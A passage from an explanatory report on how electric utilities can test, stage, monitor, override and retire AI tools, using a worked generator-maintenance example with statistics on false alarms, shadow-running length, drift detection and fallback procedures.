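A company that buys its tool needs several promises in the contract. CISA recommends that suppliers explain where their products contain AI, tell customers if they discover that the AI can give improper advice, and let the operator turn AI features off. Stewart and colleagues point out that smaller utilities often lack the bargaining power to get such terms. A small utility can still partly protect itself by running the same stored readings through the tool every week, because a change in the scores means that the model has changed.

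### How rare is "rare"?

In the agencies' case, data collection may use no more than 80 per cent of the network's capacity, and downtime should fall by 25 per cent. The only standard for false alarms is that they should be "rare" and give staff enough context to act on them, which is too vague for a tester to pass or fail a tool on.

A company can use its inspection capacity to set a limit on false alarms. In an invented example, a company has 50 generators, 10 of which fail each year, and its crews can carry out 20 extra inspections a year. If the company wants the tool to catch 8 of the 10 failures, it has 12 inspections left for false alarms, an average of one a month across the fleet. At that limit, 8 of the 20 alarms would be correct, a precision of 40 per cent. If the tool checks every generator once a day, it makes 18,250 checks a year and can raise a false alarm in only about 0.07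 per cent of them.

The downtime target sets a second limit. Suppose each breakdown stops a generator for 10 days, for a total of 100 days a year, and a planned repair takes 4 days. Catching 8 failures then saves 48 days. If each of the 12 false alarms stops a healthy generator for one day, the net saving is 36 days, above the target of 25. If each inspection takes two days, the net saving falls to 24 days, and the company misses its target by one day with the same model. The proposal therefore has to include the length of an inspection as well as the number of false alarms.

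### Tests away from the live system

CISA recommends testing a tool first on equipment set aside for that purpose, where engineers can use a rough simulation to try many versions quickly. They then test it on realistic copies of the control system with real hardware attached, and only after that on the live system.

*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* suggests starting with artificial data for which engineers know the right answers. A failure here points to a problem with the model or with how engineers framed the task. If the tool fails only on real data, missing or faulty readings are a likely cause. In the survey behind the roadmap, 65 per cent of respondents named poor data or missing links between data sources as a barrier. The generator company would lack such a link if its sensors used serial numbers and its repair log used site names.

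Simulated failures can supplement real ones but are poor evidence of a tool's detection rate. Stewart and colleagues note that simulated data are usually cleaner than real data and often leave out unusual cases that the researcher did not think of. The company should therefore report separately the share of real failures that the tool caught.

They also recommend working out in advance what would happen if a tool made its worst mistakes, such as classifying a major fault as normal. For the generator, the existing vibration protection would still stop the machine, though perhaps too late to save the bearing. Operators can rely on that protection only if it does not take its readings through the same software as the AI tool.

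The people who will use the tool then take part in trials. The trainer can give maintenance engineers a set of past cases, some with wrong alerts, and record how many wrong alerts they reject and how many correct ones they act on. A questionnaire like the one in NERC's 2024 white paper would measure only their confidence. Stewart and colleagues, citing a NERC report, make the related point that people often wrongly assume AI reasons as they do.

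### How long shadow running must last

Stewart and colleagues suggest running a tool in parallel with human decisions "for some months". This period can be set more exactly using the limit of one false alarm a month.

If false alarms occur independently, their number over T months follows a Poisson distribution. A tool exactly at the limit has a probability of e^(−T) of raising none at all. This falls to 5 per cent after three months, so three months without a false alarm would show with 95 per cent confidence that the tool is within the limit. Many good tools would fail such a strict test, but a longer trial can allow a few false alarms at the same level of confidence.

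| Length of shadow running | False alarms allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit | Chance of passing if it is a quarter of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 22% | 47% |
| 8 months | 3 | 43% | 86% |
| 12 months | 6 | 61% | 97% |
| 20 months | 12 | 79% | Over 99% |

The company should choose the trial's length from its tests on past data. A year is enough if those tests suggest a false alarm every four months, but the company should plan for 20 months if they suggest one every two months. It has to fix the length before starting, because stopping as soon as the false-alarm count looks good would give a poor tool many chances to pass. Each trial needs an extra month at the end, since an alert can't be judged false until its 30 days are over.

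A year is a sensible minimum for a trial on equipment whose readings depend on the weather, because eight months would leave out part of the year and a heatwave can set off several alarms together. A smaller fleet needs a longer trial. With 10 generators and the same limit for each machine, the 12-month trial would take five years.

It is much harder to test how often the tool misses failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 80 per cent of them, it would have to catch 14 in a row, which would take about 17 months at 10 failures a year. A tool that catches 90 per cent of failures would pass this test less than a quarter of the time. To give that tool an 80 per cent chance of passing, the trial would need to include more than 80 failures, which would take over eight years. That is too long to wait, so the company has to use evidence from other owners of the same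 generator type and keep its existing inspections in the meantime.

Acting on a serious alert during shadow running can distort the test, but ignoring it could wreck a generator. One solution is to send the alerts only to the independent engineer, who may act on one when there is a danger to people or a risk of major damage. The engineer then records what the inspection found, and crews record what they find during scheduled maintenance, so that repairs do not hide failures.

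The supplier must not change the model during the trial. If it updates the model in the ninth month, the earlier results apply to a version the company no longer uses.

### From limited use to full use

In limited use, staff start to act on alerts for part of the fleet. This is the first stage that can show whether the tool reduces downtime, but one good year is weak evidence. With an average of 10 failures a year, there will be 7 or fewer in more than one year in five by chance alone. In such a year, downtime would fall by at least 30 per cent, and the company would meet its target even without the tool. The company would learn more by recording how long each repair took after an alert and comparing it with the usual 10 days for a breakdown.

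Introducing a tool in one place at a time limits the damage from mistakes, but decisions can become misaligned when some grid operators have AI assistance and others do not, according to a RAND study cited by Stewart and colleagues. Neighbouring control rooms should therefore know who is using a new tool.

Dai and colleagues propose giving a tool more freedom only when the company has a signal it can measure, an action decided in advance and a named person who takes charge for each property that matters, such as whether staff can detect a failure and recover from it. For the generator, the signal could be the share of alerts that led staff to find real damage. If fewer than 5 of the last 20 alerts were correct, the maintenance manager would return the tool to shadow running. A tool that still had its planned precision of 40 per cent would fall below this threshold by chance about one time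 in 20.

Stewart and colleagues give the example of letting a tool act without approval once 99 per cent of its recommendations have proved correct in a trial. That criterion could never suit the generator tool, which is worth having even though 12 of its 20 alerts a year may be false. It makes more sense for a tool that gives advice all day. But a tool that makes a recommendation every 15 minutes makes 96 a day, so at 99 per cent accuracy about one a day would be wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are.

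Swissgrid's Optimizer is the clearest real example of this step. Swissgrid (2026) recalls that control-room staff were sceptical and asked why a machine should suddenly do better than they had for decades. The company says the turning point was a joint decision to try it. Neither this account nor Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* mentions a success rate that the tool had to reach first.

Swissgrid activates a slower type of reserve first and saves its fast automatic reserve for critical situations. If the Optimizer orders too little of the slower reserve, the fast reserve can probably make up the difference. The mistake would then cost money and reduce the safety margin without immediately endangering the grid.

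### Human approval or automatic limits

Human approval can catch mistakes that nobody foresaw. An engineer may know that a generator is vibrating because of building work next door, which no sensor records. But the engineer needs time to think, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that someone who has approved dozens of good recommendations in a row may start to approve them out of habit.

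Automatic limits work at any speed and don't depend on an operator staying alert. Stewart and colleagues recommend a simple rule-based check that blocks a recommendation before it takes effect if it would, for example, overload a line. But such a check covers only the cases its designers thought of. Suppose software may raise a power station's output by up to 50 MW at a time. If a stuck meter makes it order a 40 MW increase ten times in a row, each order is within the limit, but together they add 400 MW. Engineers should also limit the total, but there will be other cases they have not thought of.

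Dai and colleagues stress that a plan must remain feasible at every step, because a sequence of switching actions can overload a line halfway through even if it ends in a safe state. They add that written instructions to a generative model are not enforceable limits, so a separate program has to check what the model proposes.

CISA warns against letting language models make safety decisions because they can give plausible but false answers. Human approval solves only part of this problem. The agencies point out that false information given to a decision-maker can also lead to unsafe conditions or damaged equipment. If a language model both recommends closing a valve and summarises the pressure readings, the approver has no independent information to check the recommendation against, so they should see the original readings. The model could still find the right page of a manual or draft a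 work order, as long as someone who knows the equipment reads the result.

A third approach is to hand control back to people when the model's confidence is low. Stewart and colleagues compare this to an autopilot and say the handover must be smooth. That is unlikely if the operator has not been following events. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe an earlier design for power grids that warns operators in advance when the AI has low confidence in its actions, so that they have time to catch up. Neither the handover nor the warning helps when a model is wrong but has high confidence.

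The right protection depends mainly on how much time there is and how easily someone can reverse the action.

| Decision | Time available | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect a generator after an alert | Days | Approval by an engineer |
| Accept tomorrow's demand forecast | Hours | Approval, with automatic warnings about unusual inputs |
| Activate balancing energy | Minutes | Automatic limits on each order and on the total, with a person able to stop the tool |
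| Stop a turbine at a dangerous speed | Less than a second | Fixed protection that does not depend on the AI model |
| Restart equipment after an emergency shutdown | Minutes to hours | Approval based on evidence from outside the model |

Stewart and colleagues advise keeping people involved in high-impact decisions and allowing more autonomy in low-risk ones. This is a good starting point, but it doesn't work for the decisions in the fourth row, where the consequences are serious and no person could react in time. For those decisions, a rule that engineers can read and test in full is safer than an AI model or a person's hurried approval.

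The last row reflects what happened at Enbridge, where staff twice restarted a ruptured pipeline. It is usually safer to let software stop equipment and make people justify restarting it, except when the grid is short of power, because a needless shutdown then does harm too. A faulty update might also make a detector stop many generators at once, so the company should limit how many machines the software can stop within an hour.

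### Warnings about inputs and drift

Staff who rely on a tool need to know when it is working outside the conditions in which the company tested it. Stewart and colleagues recommend flagging any incoming data outside the range of the training data. If the proposal allowed loads of 40 to 100 per cent and the generator runs at 30, the screen should show a warning instead of a score. Range checks on single readings miss unusual combinations of readings that are each within range, but a distance measure like the one in the district heating study can catch them.

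A simple control chart can be slow to detect gradual drift. Suppose a demand model's weekly error averages 2.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The chart raises a warning when one week's error exceeds 2.9 per cent, three standard deviations above the average. If drift raises the average error to 2.3 per cent, each week has only about a 2 per cent chance of crossing that threshold, so the warning takes 44 weeks on average.

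A cumulative sum is much faster. Each week, engineers add the amount by which the error exceeds 2.15 per cent, or subtract the amount by which it falls short, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative. They investigate when the total reaches 1.5. At the new error of 2.3 per cent, the total grows by an average of 0.15 a week and reaches 1.5 in about 10 weeks. Without drift, this method raises a false warning less than once in ten years, assuming that errors follow a bell curve and that one week's error does not affect the next. During a long heatwave, errors in successive weeks are often related, so engineers should check the weather first when they get a warning.

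The generator tool has too few failures for this method, but engineers can watch the number of alerts. The company expects 20 a year. At that rate, the chance of six or more in one month is below 1 per cent, and so is the chance of none in three months. Either event deserves an investigation. A long period without alerts may mean that the generators are running well or that a sensor connection has failed.

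Stewart and colleagues also describe "watchdog" programs that some utilities use to monitor an AI tool's input data and processing time. Like a heartbeat program for alarms, they can detect a frozen tool but not one that runs on time and produces wrong results.

### Logs and overrides

CISA recommends logging an AI tool's inputs and outputs, with the time of each, under an identity clearly distinct from any human user's. Otherwise an investigator may not be able to tell whether a person or the software changed a setting. The company should also save the model version, what the screen showed and what the user decided.

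These records make it possible to track overrides, the cases in which staff reject the tool's advice. The override rate alone doesn't show whether staff are rejecting the right recommendations. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 40 are wrong, and staff override 50. The override rate of 5 per cent is close to the error rate of 4 per cent, but if only 10 of the overrides concerned wrong recommendations, staff accepted 30 wrong ones and rejected 40 sound ones.

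Someone has to check later which recommendations were right, including a random sample of those that staff accepted. It also helps to ask staff for a short reason each time they override one. If most of the reasons concern the same substation or sensor, engineers know where to look. Managers should not set a target for the override rate, since staff can meet any target by accepting or overriding more recommendations.

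### Working without the tool

CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and recommends training to maintain those skills. It does not say how often staff should practise, but a company can work this out by measuring their performance. If staff do the job without the tool every three months and their results get worse from one session to the next, the sessions are too far apart.

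Forecasters could prepare one day's forecast each month with the fallback before they see the AI model's version. Maintenance engineers could diagnose a few generators without seeing the model's scores. If a tool works in real time, operators should first practise without it in a simulator, and later on quiet days with plenty of reserve. Planned sessions also reveal faults, such as an expired password for the old software, when they do no harm.

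A fallback may involve people outside the control room. Statnett, the Norwegian grid operator, has written instructions on its fallback procedure for the companies that supply balancing power. It normally uses software to select bids across the Nordic countries, which is ordinary automation and not presented as AI. Suppliers also need such instructions when the tool is AI, because a supplier who expects an electronic order may not be ready for a phone call.

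Hydro-Québec, the Canadian utility, keeps its older demand-forecasting models running as a fallback for its AI. According to Verdict, the company began with one substation in 2018, spent five years on research and put neural networks into production in October 2023. AI is now its main model, and staff step in when its forecasts differ widely from those of the older models.

A large difference between two models' forecasts shows that something is unusual, but not which model is right. During a heatwave on 22 May 2024, the older of Hydro-Québec's two conventional models predicted a fall in demand that never came, and an operator had to correct its forecast by 1,500 MW, while the AI model got it right. Always using the older model when the forecasts differed would have made that day's forecast worse. One heatwave can't show which model is generally better in extreme weather, although Sylvain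 Clermont, who led a United Nations case study of the project, told Verdict that AI models are starting to do better on unusual days.

Clermont expects Hydro-Québec to drop the old model once it is confident in the new one. That would save the work of adjusting a model with hundreds of parameters. But staff would lose the comparison they now use to notice a strange forecast, and they would have no fallback they are practised in using. Hydro-Québec could instead keep a much simpler model for both purposes, which would take less work than maintaining the old one.

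### Approval after a change

Testing an AI tool differs from testing ordinary software because new data can change the tool's answers even when nobody has edited the program. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* therefore allows a tool to move back down its readiness scale, which runs from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (full operation). Retraining on user feedback can send a tool from level 9 back to 7 for new tests. A review can send it from level 7 back to 4, in the development stage, if it performs worse in the real setting than in the laboratory.

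Stewart and colleagues recommend checking the tool again about once a year and after major changes to the system, such as a new solar farm. They also say that operators should be told about any change in the tool's behaviour.

Full approval after every change is impossible for a tool like ERCOT's, which retrains its models every day, but a company can approve the retraining procedure instead. Each new version would have to match or beat the previous one on a fixed set of past days, including the most difficult ones, before the software puts it into use. If it fails, the previous version stays in use. Engineers would still repeat the earlier stages whenever someone adds an input, changes the type of model or gives the tool a new purpose. They also need to add recent difficult days to the fixed set because it goes out of date.

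If each daily version is allowed an error 1 per cent higher than the one before, the error can grow by more than a third in 30 days without any version failing its check. Engineers should therefore also compare every new version with the one they first approved.

The company needs to store each version of the tool with its settings and training data so that it can return to an earlier one within minutes. Switching back is quick only if the older version still works with current inputs, which is worth testing before an emergency.

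### Withdrawal and retirement

CISA tells companies to set thresholds at which they go back to systems without AI. It leaves the figures to them. For the generator tool, the thresholds could look like this:

| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing readings, or readings outside the tested range | Any | Show no score for that generator |
| Number of alerts | Six in a month, or none for three months | Investigate within a week |
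| Correct alerts | Fewer than 5 of the last 20 | Return to shadow running |
| Failures without a warning | Five in a year | Return to shadow running |
| Different scores for the same stored readings | Any unexplained difference | Switch off the alerts until the supplier explains it |

The company expects about two missed failures a year, and a tool that performed as planned would miss five or more by chance in about one year in 20. The triggers based on correct alerts and missed failures take months to respond, which is acceptable here because the old inspections continue. A tool that acts within minutes would need triggers that respond within minutes too, such as an automatic stop when its orders and the grid's actual imbalance point in opposite directions for several periods in a row.

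Anyone on duty should be able to switch the tool off without first proving that it is wrong. Only people who have seen the evidence should decide to switch it back on. Stewart and colleagues suggest a committee within the utility to review the AI's results and any incidents, and this committee could also make that decision. But staff would soon stop switching the tool off if they had to defend each decision to the committee.

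Retiring a tool permanently takes more preparation than stopping it temporarily. Other software may use the tool's scores, for instance to order spare parts or to estimate which generators will be available next month. Engineers have to find and replace these connections first. If the company reduced its inspections while using the tool, it needs to restore them, and possibly rehire or retrain people, before it switches the tool off.

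The company should keep the records after it retires the tool, because a generator can fail years after receiving a low risk score. If the company retired the tool because it missed failures, its last low scores are also suspect, and the generators that received them should be among the first that crews inspect.
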